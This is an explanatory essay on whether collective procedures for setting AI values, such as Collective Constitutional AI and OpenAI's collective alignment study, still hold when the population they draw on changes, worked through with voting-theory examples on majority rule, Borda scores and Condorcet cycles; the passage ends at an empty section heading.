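# Do collective procedures for setting AI values still work when the population changes?

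## What does it mean for the population behind an AI's values to change?

Developers of AI assistants have to decide how those assistants should behave. A value specification is whatever sets this intended behaviour. It may be a written document, like the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models; a rubric, which lists criteria for marking responses; or a reward model, a second model that learns from people's comparisons of responses and then scores what the assistant writes during training. Usually a small number of people inside a company make the choices, but some developers and researchers have instead asked members of the public and combined their answers into a specification. This process is called a collective input procedure.

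The source population is the people who answer, and the target population is the people to whom the developer applies the result. The two rarely coincide. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that the data behind reward models has often come from crowdworkers, technology workers and university students. It reports finding only one step towards a participatory constitution, which included only US citizens. Meanwhile, ChatGPT had reached around 10% of the world's adults by July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues.

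Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual judgments into collective decisions, supplies most of the tools for asking whether a result carries over from one population to another. Its standard definitions, however, hold the people and the options fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that, under these definitions, majority rule among two people and majority rule among three are different mathematical objects. But a country has to pick a voting method before anyone knows who the voters and candidates will be in thirty years, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) acknowledges. AI developers face the same problem over a shorter period, since the population behind an AI's values can double within a year.

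### From a group of people to a specification

A collective input procedure has five steps, and the population enters at every one.

The developer first recruits participants. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) distinguish the stakeholder population, everyone the system will affect, from the smaller group a developer can feasibly query. Ideally the smaller group's feedback leads to nearly the same system as everyone's would. But somebody has to decide who counts as "everyone". For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults and screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. They argue that developers should name the public they mean, so that nobody takes the result for a universal one.

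Next, the developer asks participants for their judgments. Participants might vote on statements, compare two responses, rank several, give scores or write freely. Conitzer and colleagues want a format that people find natural, that reveals something about their values and that can be used in training. Free-form comments meet the first two criteria but, with the methods of 2024, not the third. In some procedures participants also write the statements that others vote on, so a different population would change the statements as well as the votes.

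To combine the judgments, an aggregation rule takes each participant's preferences as input, sometimes weighted, and returns a collective choice or ranking. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right weights for different groups may vary between stages of development, and that the weights should also be set democratically.

The next step is to turn participants' input into a specification. For a constitution, editors merge duplicate statements and reword them as instructions, so the result depends on the editors' reading of what participants meant. A reward model is fitted to people's judgments and has to extrapolate far beyond them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026) lists three directions of extrapolation: from the responses that people judged to new responses, from the prompts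 in the dataset to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to a broader population of users.

Finally, the developer trains the assistant on the specification, and another group of people, the raters, evaluates the assistant. If the raters come from the same country as the participants, as they did for Huang and colleagues, a good score is weak evidence of how anyone else would rate it.

### Three answers to a political question

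Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the voting age should fall to sixteen. The assistant can refuse to discuss it (R), give a balanced overview of the arguments (N, for neutral) or give an opinion (O). Designers face roughly this choice. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup et al., 2026) proposes national AI constitutions that citizens keep revising. It describes three ways to handle a provision on which people persistently disagree: present the range of reasonable positions, follow one formulation by default, or abstain and defer to a human.

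Each person's ranking lists the best option first, so RNO means R over N over O. Someone who wants machines kept out of politics might hold RNO. NOR suits a person who wants information and has no use for a refusal. ORN is probably rarer, but it makes sense for someone who wants to hear the AI's opinion and would rather get no answer than a summary of both sides.

A profile is the list of all participants' preferences. Take a profile of five people, three with RNO and two with NOR. Majority rule ranks one option above another when more people prefer it in a head-to-head comparison:

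| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R against N | 3 | 2 |
| R against O | 3 | 2 |
| N against O | 5 | 0 |

R beats both of the others. That makes R the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other by majority.

With three options, the Borda score gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last. R gets 6 points, N gets 7 and O gets 2, so N wins. Adding up each option's votes in the table gives the same totals. N, for example, has 2 votes against R and 5 against O. N wins seven of its ten comparisons, so its average chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn alternative is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for R. Halpern and colleagues define the score as this average chance, which suits reward models because nobody can rank every response an assistant might give.

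So the same five people produce different specifications under two defensible voting rules. Condorcet and Borda began the debate over such rules in the eighteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* treats it as unsettled. In this case, the question is whether a bare majority's first choice should beat an option that nobody ranks last.

Now suppose the two NOR people come to prefer a refusal to an opinion but still put N first, so their ranking becomes NRO. Nobody has changed how they rank R against N, yet R's Borda score rises to 8 while N's stays at 7, and R wins. The Borda score therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two. Majority rule satisfies this condition, and R beats N by three to two both before and after the change.

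Majority rule has a different weakness, which is that it can fail to produce a winner. If three people rank the options RNO, NOR and ORN, then two of them prefer R to N, two prefer N to O, and two prefer O to R. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Every option loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others head-to-head. Arrow's impossibility theorem extends the problem well beyond majority rule.

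Whether a cycle can occur depends on the preference domain, the set of rankings we assume people in the population could hold. Suppose nobody puts N last. The domain then contains RNO, NRO, NOR and ONR, and majority rule cannot cycle over these three options. A developer who has surveyed only such people could reasonably conclude that majority rule is safe. One person with the ranking ORN breaks the assumption, though it takes more than one such person to cause a cycle in a large vote.

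### Four kinds of change

The mix of groups may change while each group's views stay the same. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users with names that suggest a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Khandelwal's *How do Indians use ChatGPT?*, which uses OpenAI's data, found that people aged 18 to 24 accounted for more than 52% of ChatGPT use in India in July 2024, and that every other age group has gained share since. These figures don't measure values, and the shifts matter to a specification only if women and men, or the young and the old, rank options such as R, N and O differently. If they do, the old result gives each group the weight it had among the earlier users.

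New groups that were never surveyed may also join the population. In February 2026 India was ChatGPT's largest market outside the United States, with more than 100 million weekly users, according to Mint's *ChatGPT crosses 100 million weekly users in India*. By November the head of OpenAI's Indian business, Prabhjeet Singh, said that India was the largest market in the world and that its user base had doubled since January, though he gave no current total, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) notes. Singh expects further growth to depend on Hindi and regional languages because most of the country does not use English as its main language, according to 杨's *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (2026), published on the Chinese technology site DoNews. If only the mix of surveyed groups changes, a developer can reweight the old answers, but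 it has no answers to reweight for a group that was absent from the survey.

People who have already been asked for their views may also change their minds. Deliberative opinion polls encourage this on purpose. The organisers ask participants for their preferences, let them discuss the matter in groups, and ask again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experimental evidence from such polls consistent with the idea that discussion leads people to arrange the options along a shared scale, but cautions that the question needs more empirical work. Opinions also change without organised discussion. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that developers may need to ask affected populations again from time to time because public attitudes, laws and the capabilities of models all keep changing. Beltoft and colleagues link this change over time to disagreement within a population at a single moment,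 since a lasting minority view is often the source of the next revision. In formal terms, the same people with new rankings simply make a new profile.

Lastly, the questions or contexts may change while the people and their opinions stay the same. Khandelwal reports that the share of Indian users who sought technical help from ChatGPT fell between July 2024 and September 2026, while practical help and multimedia grew most. A rater's judgments about explanations of code are a poor guide to how an assistant should give personal advice. Context can matter even when the question is the same. Someone may hold NOR for a chatbot on her own phone and RNO for the assistant on a government benefits site without contradicting herself. Beltoft and colleagues think that abstaining is often right in high-stakes public services.

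These changes tend to happen together, which makes it hard to work out afterwards why a specification stopped fitting the population. The Indian figures alone suggest three of them.

### Sound in what sense?

In the example of the five people, three with RNO and two with NOR, a developer applies majority rule, gets R, and writes into the specification that the assistant should decline contested political questions. Then the population changes. Someone who says the procedure is still sound might mean that the rule gives a coherent answer, with no cycle, when the developer runs it on the new population. They might mean that the rule still satisfies the properties the developer chose it for, such as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Or they might mean that the result is still the answer the target population would have given if the developer had asked them. Some of these can easily hold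 without the others.

Suppose the mix shifts so that the target population has two people with RNO and three with NOR. Majority rule still works on them and keeps all its properties. It ranks N first, O second and R third. But the existing specification requires the assistant to refuse, and these five people would have chosen the overview. The economist Ian Little objected to Arrow in 1952 that when tastes change we should expect a new social ordering, and need not require it to resemble the old one in any particular way. On that view the rule is not at fault here, and the error is keeping its old output.

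If a new group of two people with the ranking ORN joins instead, the population grows to seven. R then beats N by five to two, N beats O by five to two, and O beats R by four to three. Because these results form a cycle, majority rule no longer gives a coherent answer, even though it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives on every profile. There is therefore no answer that the target population would have given under majority rule. The developer would need another rule to break the cycle, and the seven people might well disagree about which one to use.

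A procedure can also keep giving the right answer after the population changes but lose the property it was chosen for. Suppose a developer believes that everybody puts O last, so that the preference domain contains only RNO and NRO. The developer adopts the Borda score because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives on that domain, where the order of R and N depends only on how many people prefer each. Two people hold RNO, three hold NRO, and N wins by 8 points to 7. Later the three change their minds about O and switch to NOR. N still wins, with 8 points against 4 for R and 3 for O, so the specification suits the new population as well as it did the old one. But the domain now includes NOR, and the developer could not tell from the result that the Borda score no longer satisfies independence on it. The earlier example, in which R overtook N because two people reconsidered O,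 shows this failure using only the rankings RNO, NRO and NOR.

Users presumably care most about a match with the target population's own answer, which is the hardest of the three to establish. Establishing it requires a survey of the target population, and a developer who had one would hardly need the old survey. Properties are much easier to check, since a proof can cover every profile in a preference domain before anybody has answered a question. Arrow wanted rules that work for many profiles for much the same reason, since people look for a rule before they know everyone's preferences. Such a proof holds for a new population only if that population's rankings stay inside the domain.

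## How do existing procedures turn public input into rules for AI?

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about a thousand Americans vote on rules for a chatbot, a procedure they named Collective Constitutional AI. Bachmann and colleagues point out that it has no formal guarantees and doesn't draw on established results from social choice. The procedure's designers picked an aggregation rule that seemed fair, then made many smaller decisions about screening, wording and cut-offs. Anyone repeating the procedure with another population has to copy those decisions or make new ones, so the decisions deserve as much attention as the rule.

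### Voting on statements

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 participants through a survey company, matching US adults on age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools did not let them match on race. Participants also had to be familiar with generative AI, which meant having discussed it with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The researchers added this screen because people in pilots without it were confused and sent in spam or off-topic text. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But passing the screen required more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the people who passed must be a narrower group than that 58%.

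Participants used Polis, a platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and submit their own for others to vote on. They had to cast 30 votes before they could submit a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The paper reports an average of 34 votes per person, but that total divided among 1,002 people would be 38 each. The total may include votes from participants whom the researchers later removed as invalid.

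The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements by itself and kept 275, about a quarter. Most of its criteria for removal are hard to object to (duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks), but it also removed statements that asked for something a constitution can't provide. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything.

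The researchers had also written 21 seed statements to show participants what a usable rule looked like. They think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because only the first few voters would have been more likely to see them. However, at least nine of the seeds reappear in the published constitution, either nearly word for word or merged with similar statements, which gives some reason for doubt. Participants might well have proposed the same rules unprompted, since hardly anyone objects to an AI that avoids threats and cruelty, but different seeds could have influenced the constitution differently.

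The researchers needed opinion groups before they could score the statements. Polis treats each participant's votes as a point in a space with one dimension per statement. It reduces this space to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people differ most, and then sorts the points into clusters with k-means. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, reports that Polis looks for at most five groups and, as votes arrive, starts each new calculation from the previous result. The first calculation's random starting point has little effect, since repeated runs produced identical groupings in 97.8% of cases.

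Huang and colleagues ended up with two groups, one of 708 people and one of 386, apparently counted before they removed invalid participants. They ranked statements by group-aware consensus, which is the product, across the groups, of the estimated probability that a random member agrees with the statement. Their equation leaves open how to estimate these probabilities. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page from the nonprofit behind Polis, suggests adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes. If A₁ of the N₁ votes from the first group are agreements, and A₂ of the N₂ votes from the second, the score is

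(A₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(N₂ + 2)

with one more factor for each further group. A "pass" counts as a vote, so it lowers the score. The added numbers give a statement with no votes an estimate of one half in each group, and they hold back statements with very few votes. Suppose 90 of 100 voters in one group agree, and 4 of 5 in the other. The raw rates multiply to 0.72, while the smoothed score is 0.64.

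Two statements can have equal support overall and very different scores. Suppose there are two groups, one twice the size of the other. If 80% of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.64 before smoothing. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group agree with another statement, overall support is also 80%, but the score is only 0.475. The Computational Democracy Project intends the rule to let even one small group, united in opposition, keep a statement from scoring well.

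The formula does not include the sizes of the groups. If the larger group doubled and nobody changed their views, every score would stay practically the same, as long as Polis still drew the same two groups. So group-aware consensus should be more stable than a simple headcount when the mix of groups shifts. But Polis derives the groups from participants' votes, so a different mix of participants can move the boundaries between groups. An additional group also adds a factor to the product, and the Computational Democracy Project itself warns that scores can vary significantly with the grouping.

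### From the vote to a trained model

Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The votes ranked the statements but didn't set a cutoff, so the researchers based it on Anthropic's existing constitution, which company employees had written. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took statements from the top of the public's list until they also had 95. Matching the number kept the training comparable and was meant to reduce the risk of it failing. The lowest score they admitted was 0.723, which is a demanding threshold. A statement with equal support in both groups needs about 85% agreement in each to reach it, and no statement can reach it with less than 72% in either.

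Statements on which the groups disagreed did not make it into the constitution. These included a seed statement that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and another that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare, so the constitution favors neither view. The researchers also left the model to handle trade-offs between the included principles.

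Three people then merged similar statements by hand, partly so that an idea would not gain weight just because several participants had submitted it. Huang and colleagues concede that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and say they are not sure they made the right trade-off. In Anthropic's own constitution, by contrast, the word "harmless" appears six times. Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two responses, because Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, has a model judge which of two responses fits a principle better. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This small change means that one response always wins the comparison, even if neither is respectful.

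The public constitution has 75 principles and Anthropic's has 58, and the researchers found roughly 50% overlap in the concepts. The public version puts more stress on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers do not discuss another difference that matters a good deal for other populations. Anthropic's constitution has four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised societies, while the public version has none, even though a seed statement asked for respect for non-Western perspectives. American participants may have had less reason than a company with customers abroad to think about people outside the United States.

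The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions to see what the public's version changed. The two performed almost identically on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. On harm, the models scored 0 and 22, a barely significant difference, but the result is hard to interpret because the researchers call the measure harmlessness in the paper's text and harmfulness in its table. They had reported no significant difference on harm in an earlier post.

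The public constitution asks for balanced information on all sides, which is close to option N in the voting-age example. Yet on multiple-choice political questions from opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans than the other model's, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues believe this is because the public model declined to answer more often. A survey question that asks for an opinion leaves little room for an overview, so the refusals don't necessarily contradict what participants wanted. But the researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, so if a developer applied the public constitution to a new population and people disliked the model, it would be hard to tell whether the principles or the training caused the problem.

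### Comparing the public with an existing document

OpenAI started with an existing specification, the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States, and looked for places where the participants disagreed with the document.

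Participants did not have to read the Model Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts that the researchers had chosen because the right behaviour was open to debate. For each prompt, the participant ranked four responses and explained the ranking. Three of the responses represented different realistic opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers also built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that reads the Model Spec and ranks the same four responses according to it.

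Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average. If this figure refers to pairs of responses, a random ranking would reach 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The researchers then tried two ways of turning these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model drafted the changes, the ranker reranked the responses under each revised text, and the procedure kept the changes that raised agreement with the participants. In the other version, a researcher read the participants' input and proposed changes, and a reasoning model then classified each change as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the participants' written explanations. The researcher noticed things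 that the automated version missed. From one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. This version would not work for a million participants, however, because one researcher cannot read that many explanations.

The automated version contains a voting rule, although OpenAI does not describe it that way. Of the five people from earlier, three ranked the responses RNO and two ranked them NOR, which gives fifteen pairwise judgments. Of all possible rankings, RNO matches the most judgments, with 11, followed by NRO with 10 and NOR with 9. A procedure that edits the specification to raise this agreement would therefore push it towards refusal, the Condorcet winner, even though the Borda score favours the overview. The result also depends on who took part. Unless the researchers reweight the data, a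 country with a third of the participants has about a third of the influence, and someone who ranked responses to twenty prompts counts four times as much as someone who did five.

OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals went into the Model Spec. They adopted some, deferred others, and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some proposals only clarified wording that already matched participants' preferences, while others would have changed a principle. The reviewers weighed factors that don't show up in rankings of single responses, such as whether a permissive rule would enable mass manipulation. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy of instructions, so the public had the most influence on the details.

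OpenAI acknowledges several limits. Participants had to read English, although they could write their explanations in their native language. The work focused on preferences that people shared, but disagreements within the crowd reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone. The researchers never showed participants the final proposals. The ranker's results may also depend on its underlying model, because the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation. Suppose a second survey in 2027 used a newer model as the ranker and found that agreement had dropped to 70%. The drop could come from a change in the population or from a change in how the ranker applies the Model Spec, and separating the two would require running the old ranker on the new answers.

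### Weighting criteria prompt by prompt

The same participants also supplied data for a different kind of specification. A ranking shows which response people liked but not why, so *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria that people had judged and written during OpenAI's study. After ranking the responses to a prompt, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add and rate their own. Other participants did not see these additions. The researchers used language models to filter out unclear or irrelevant entries, which left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

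They turned these into two rubrics for every prompt. The full rubric keeps all the usable criteria, including those that conflict. Each criterion has the weight

mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

and a response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it satisfies, divided by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but only a little more. A criterion needs sixteen times as many raters to double its weight. Suppose sixteen people give a ready-made criterion a mean rating of 6. Its weight is 12. One person who writes a criterion and gives it a 10 creates an item with a weight of 10, nearly as much as the sixteen people have together. The full rubric therefore leaves a lot of room for individual voices. It also leaves room for individual quirks.

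Disagreement about a ready-made criterion has the opposite effect. If eight people rate it 8 and eight rate it −8, the mean is zero and the criterion has no influence on the score, just as if nobody had cared about it. If the population then shifts so that twelve people rate it 8 and four rate it −8, the mean rises to 4 and the weight to 8, although nobody has changed their mind. A developer with a rubric fitted to the first population would have to go back to the individual ratings to see that the next population might feel strongly about this criterion.

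The core rubric is much shorter. Language models, with human review, rewrite every criterion so that satisfying it counts in a response's favor, merge criteria that repeat each other, and select up to four mutually compatible ones with the highest average ratings. About 95% of prompts have four. A response's score is the share of these criteria it satisfies, with each weighted equally.

One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full rubric, participants on balance favoured including relevant Islamic context and avoiding moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The core rubric contains neither. Its criteria are a neutral and culturally sensitive tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and some simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among the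 participants.

Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a way to diagnose how models behave, and warn against treating them as an objective measure of quality. The scores predict individual choices only modestly well. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of comparisons, among both returning and new participants. If the population changes, the full rubric's main advantage is that the ratings behind it are public. They suggest reporting results under alternative weightings or for subgroups, which is impossible when only four criteria remain.

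### Asking which value is wiser

Existing procedures measure how many people agree with something or how much they like it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that people can vote for the same sentence without sharing a value. They cite examples from Collective Constitutional AI, such as the statement that the AI should be fun. At least one of their examples is poorly chosen, since "AI should not give advice" had too little support to enter the constitution. But the constitution does contain principles that support the objection, such as those that tell the model to choose the "most acceptable" or "most worthwhile" response. Two populations could both support such a principle almost unanimously and want opposite behaviour from the model.

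In their alternative, a chatbot interviews participants about what matters to them in a specific situation and writes each answer up as a values card, which describes what to pay attention to when choosing a response. If the situation is a Christian girl considering an abortion, one participant's card might be about whether the AI can help her make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another's about whether it can help her find people with more life experience. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser for that situation. Their judgments form a moral graph, a collection of triples that each contain a situation and two cards, the second judged wiser than the first. A model is supposed to follow the values ranked wisest in the graph.

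Each comparison is tied to a situation, so a developer knows which questions the public has answered. The developer has no similar assurance that the answers would hold for other people. Participants' judgments about which values are wiser can form a cycle, just as preferences can, and the graph depends on who contributed a card. In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive prompts, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled them as experts. This is perhaps the trial's most attractive result, but it also means that a sample without such women could have produced a different graph.

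Klingefjord and colleagues found that 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as wisest. This is good evidence that people on the losing side accepted the outcome. But the researchers asked only people who had taken part, and people tend to be more forgiving of a process in which they had a say. Users from another population would not have had a say, so they may be less forgiving.

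### Keeping the disagreement in the text

Beltoft and colleagues (2026) propose living constitutions, which would change what happens to statements that divide the public. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is settled if nobody materially objects to it after deliberation. An underdetermined provision stays open until the developer knows where the system will run, for instance because countries have conflicting laws.

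For a contested provision, the constitution includes a main version and at least one minority version with equal standing, along with a record of who advanced each and why. A disagreement qualifies only if it persists after informed deliberation, concerns values rather than facts, and is shared by a constituency rather than held by scattered individuals. The same body drafts all the versions, because a minority's text might otherwise be worse written than the majority's.

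In the American vote, this process might have kept both the statement about the common good and the one about personal responsibility. A developer facing a new population could then check whether the old minority had become the majority and, if it had, would already have a text that reflected its view. The record would still cover only disagreements that existed in the source population. So far, Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half of the simulated citizens were bad actors, but they assumed that people acting in good faith held three quarters of the seats on the deliberative body. In a real country, people would probably fight over who got those seats.

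### How far the results are meant to reach

Most of the researchers make weaker claims about their results than a developer might be tempted to make. OpenAI's study has the widest gap between the people asked and the people affected, because about a thousand people who read English helped revise one set of defaults for users everywhere.

| Work | Source population | Rule | Claimed scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
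| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | Rank statements by group-aware consensus; keep the top 95 ideas | The US public, with no claim to reflect other publics |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | Propose changes where participants and the Model Spec Ranker disagree; internal reviewers decide | Default behaviour of OpenAI's models, as an early experiment with a small sample |
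| Hitzig and colleagues, full rubric | The same participants | Mean rating times the fourth root of the number of raters, summed over satisfied criteria | The views of the people surveyed, for diagnosis and research |
| Hitzig and colleagues, core rubric | The same participants | Share satisfied of up to four compatible, highly rated criteria | The dominant preferences of the people surveyed |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 Americans, a representative sample | Judgments of which value is wiser in a given situation | A trial on three prompts, of a method meant to extend to new situations |
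| Beltoft and colleagues | Simulated citizens | Deliberation, with minority versions of contested provisions | One country at a time, with Denmark as the example |

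## When does a voting rule that suits one population fail for another?

Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, every voting rule breaks at least one of four modest conditions. Maskin (2024) lists them in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. The rule must return a collective ranking, free of cycles, for every set of individual rankings that people could conceivably submit (unrestricted domain). If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must too (the Pareto principle). No single person may get their way on every pair of options regardless of what the others prefer. Finally, the rule must satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives.

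The unrestricted domain condition differs from the others because it concerns the people as well as the rule. Maskin defends it by arguing that ruling out preferences in advance could be difficult. But a real population may not hold all six possible rankings of three options, and if certain rankings are missing, Arrow's theorem no longer applies and majority rule can meet all the other conditions. A rule that suits one population can therefore fail after it changes, just because newcomers hold rankings that nobody held before.

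### Rankings that prevent a cycle

Duncan Black described the best-known case, single-peaked preferences, in 1948. The options stand in a line, and people like an option less the further it lies to either side of their favourite. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2008) illustrates this with the US presidential election of 2000. Ralph Nader stood furthest to the left and Pat Buchanan furthest to the right, and between them came Al Gore and, to his right, George W. Bush. A Gore supporter might put either Nader or Bush second, but would be unlikely to prefer Buchanan to Bush, who is closer to Gore.

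The three answers to the voting-age question also form a line, from refusing (R) through the balanced overview (N) to giving an opinion (O). Someone who likes R best should then prefer N to O, someone who likes O best should prefer N to R, and someone who likes N best can rank R and O in either order. That leaves the four rankings in which N is not last. These rankings make up the domain from the earlier example, where majority rule cannot cycle.

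It can't because, when people are lined up by their favourites, the favourite of the person in the middle beats every other option. The person in the middle and everyone further right prefer it to any option to its left, and together they are a majority. The same is true of any option to its right, with the majority made up of the person in the middle and everyone further left.

Suppose 45% of a source population rank three options in the order RNO, 20% rank them NRO and 35% rank them ONR. If people are lined up from those who favor R to those who favor O, the middle person is among the 20% who rank N first. In head-to-head votes, N beats R with 55% and beats O with 65%, although the fewest people rank it first.

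Amartya Sen's 1966 condition, value restriction, covers more cases. It requires that any three options include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of the 2002 French presidential election, in which nearly everyone ranked Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or last among the three main candidates. An AI's political opinions might divide people in the same way. If everyone ranks O either first or last, majority rule cannot cycle, even if some people rank the options ORN, with N last.

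A cycle can occur only if voters hold all three rankings in a specific set. If a majority prefers R to N and a majority prefers N to O, the two majorities overlap, so somebody must rank R first, N second and O third (RNO). If a majority also prefers O to R, then by the same reasoning others must hold NOR and ORN. A cycle in the other direction requires RON, ONR and NRO. If no voter puts a particular option in a particular position, each set loses one ranking. For example, if nobody puts N last, ORN and RON both disappear, so neither cycle can occur. Sen's condition is therefore exactly what majority rule needs, apart from ties.

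Now suppose the developer applies the procedure to a target population in which 35% hold RNO, 33% NOR and 32% ORN. *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) uses these percentages for an election with three candidates.

| Contest | Source population | Target population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R against N | N wins with 55% | R wins with 67% |
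| N against O | N wins with 65% | N wins with 68% |
| O against R | R wins with 65% | O wins with 65% |

In the target population, R beats N, N beats O and O beats R, each time with about two thirds of the vote. Asking more people from the same population would only confirm this cycle.

Other rules do select a winner. Plurality rule picks the option that the most people rank first, which is R with 35%. The Borda score also selects R, with an average of 1.02 points per person against 1.01 for N and 0.97 for O. But 65% of these people prefer O to R, and if the developer dropped N from the list, O would win under both rules.

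A specification can also go out of date even if majority preferences don't form a cycle. If 6% of the source population change their ranking from ONR to ORN, everyone still puts O first or last. But R now beats N by 51 to 49 and O by 65 to 35, so the answer changes from the overview (N) to the refusal (R).

### The rule that works in the most places

Since no rule works for every population, Dasgupta and Maskin ask in the 2008 paper which one works for the widest range of them. In their model, a voting rule takes a profile and a list of available options and selects a winner. They say that a rule works well on a preference domain if it satisfies five axioms for every profile that people with those rankings could form:

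- **Pareto:** if everyone prefers one available option to another, the other does not win.
- **Anonymity:** the winner stays the same if people swap rankings with one another.
- **Neutrality:** if the options swap names, the winner changes name with them.
- **Independence:** a winner remains the winner when some of the other options are no longer available.
- **Generic decisiveness:** there is exactly one winner, except when people divide in one of a few exact proportions, such as half and half.

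This version of independence comes from John Nash and concerns what happens when the list of options gets shorter, unlike Arrow's, which concerns how a collective ranking orders two options. Developers encounter Nash's version whenever a moderator removes a statement or an engineer drops a candidate response.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove that no voting rule works well on the domain of all rankings, a result related to Arrow's theorem. They also show that majority rule works well on every domain where any other rule does. Conversely, suppose majority rule works well on a domain and, exact ties aside, another rule picks a different winner for some profile from that domain. Then there is a domain on which majority rule works well and the other rule does not.

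The Borda score is an example of this. Suppose 55% hold RNO and 45% hold NOR. Two rankings can't produce a cycle, so majority rule works well, and it picks R by 55 to 45. The Borda score picks N, with 1.45 points per person against 1.10 for R and 0.45 for O. Now remove O, which came last under both rules. Each person gives one point to their favourite of the two remaining options, and R wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Under the Borda score, the assistant therefore gives an overview if the survey includes O and refuses if it doesn't, even though O had no chance of winning.

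Dasgupta and Maskin work out how much agreement each rule needs:

| Rule | Condition on every three options | Rankings that must be missing, out of six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority rule | One option is never first, never second or never last | At least two |
| Plurality rule | One option is never first | At least two |
| Borda score | Everyone puts one of the options in the same place | At least four |

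By this standard, plurality rule fails even in the source population, where each of the three options is somebody's favourite. It picks R with 45%, but if O is not available, the people who ranked the options ONR move to N, which wins with 55%. The Borda score needs more agreement than almost any real public has. It works well if everyone ranks O last, as the developer in the earlier example believed they did, but a single new ranking is enough to end this agreement.

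Majority rule's condition is also harder to meet when there are many options, because it must hold for every set of three. OpenAI's participants ranked four responses, which contain only four such sets. The 275 statements that survived moderation in Collective Constitutional AI contain about 3.4 million. That is too many for any developer to check by reasoning about each one, although a few broad dimensions of opinion might account for most of them.

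The theorems also assume a large population. Dasgupta and Maskin model the voters as a continuum, which makes exact ties negligible, and say that a large finite number would also work. Earlier versions of the result required an odd number of voters, an assumption they find unappealing because it presumably holds only half the time. A thousand survey participants are close enough to a continuum, since they tie only about 2.5% of the time if each is equally likely to favour either of two options. But a developer who sets rules prompt by prompt may have only ten people per prompt, who would tie about a quarter of the time under the same assumption.

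### Why the theorems hold

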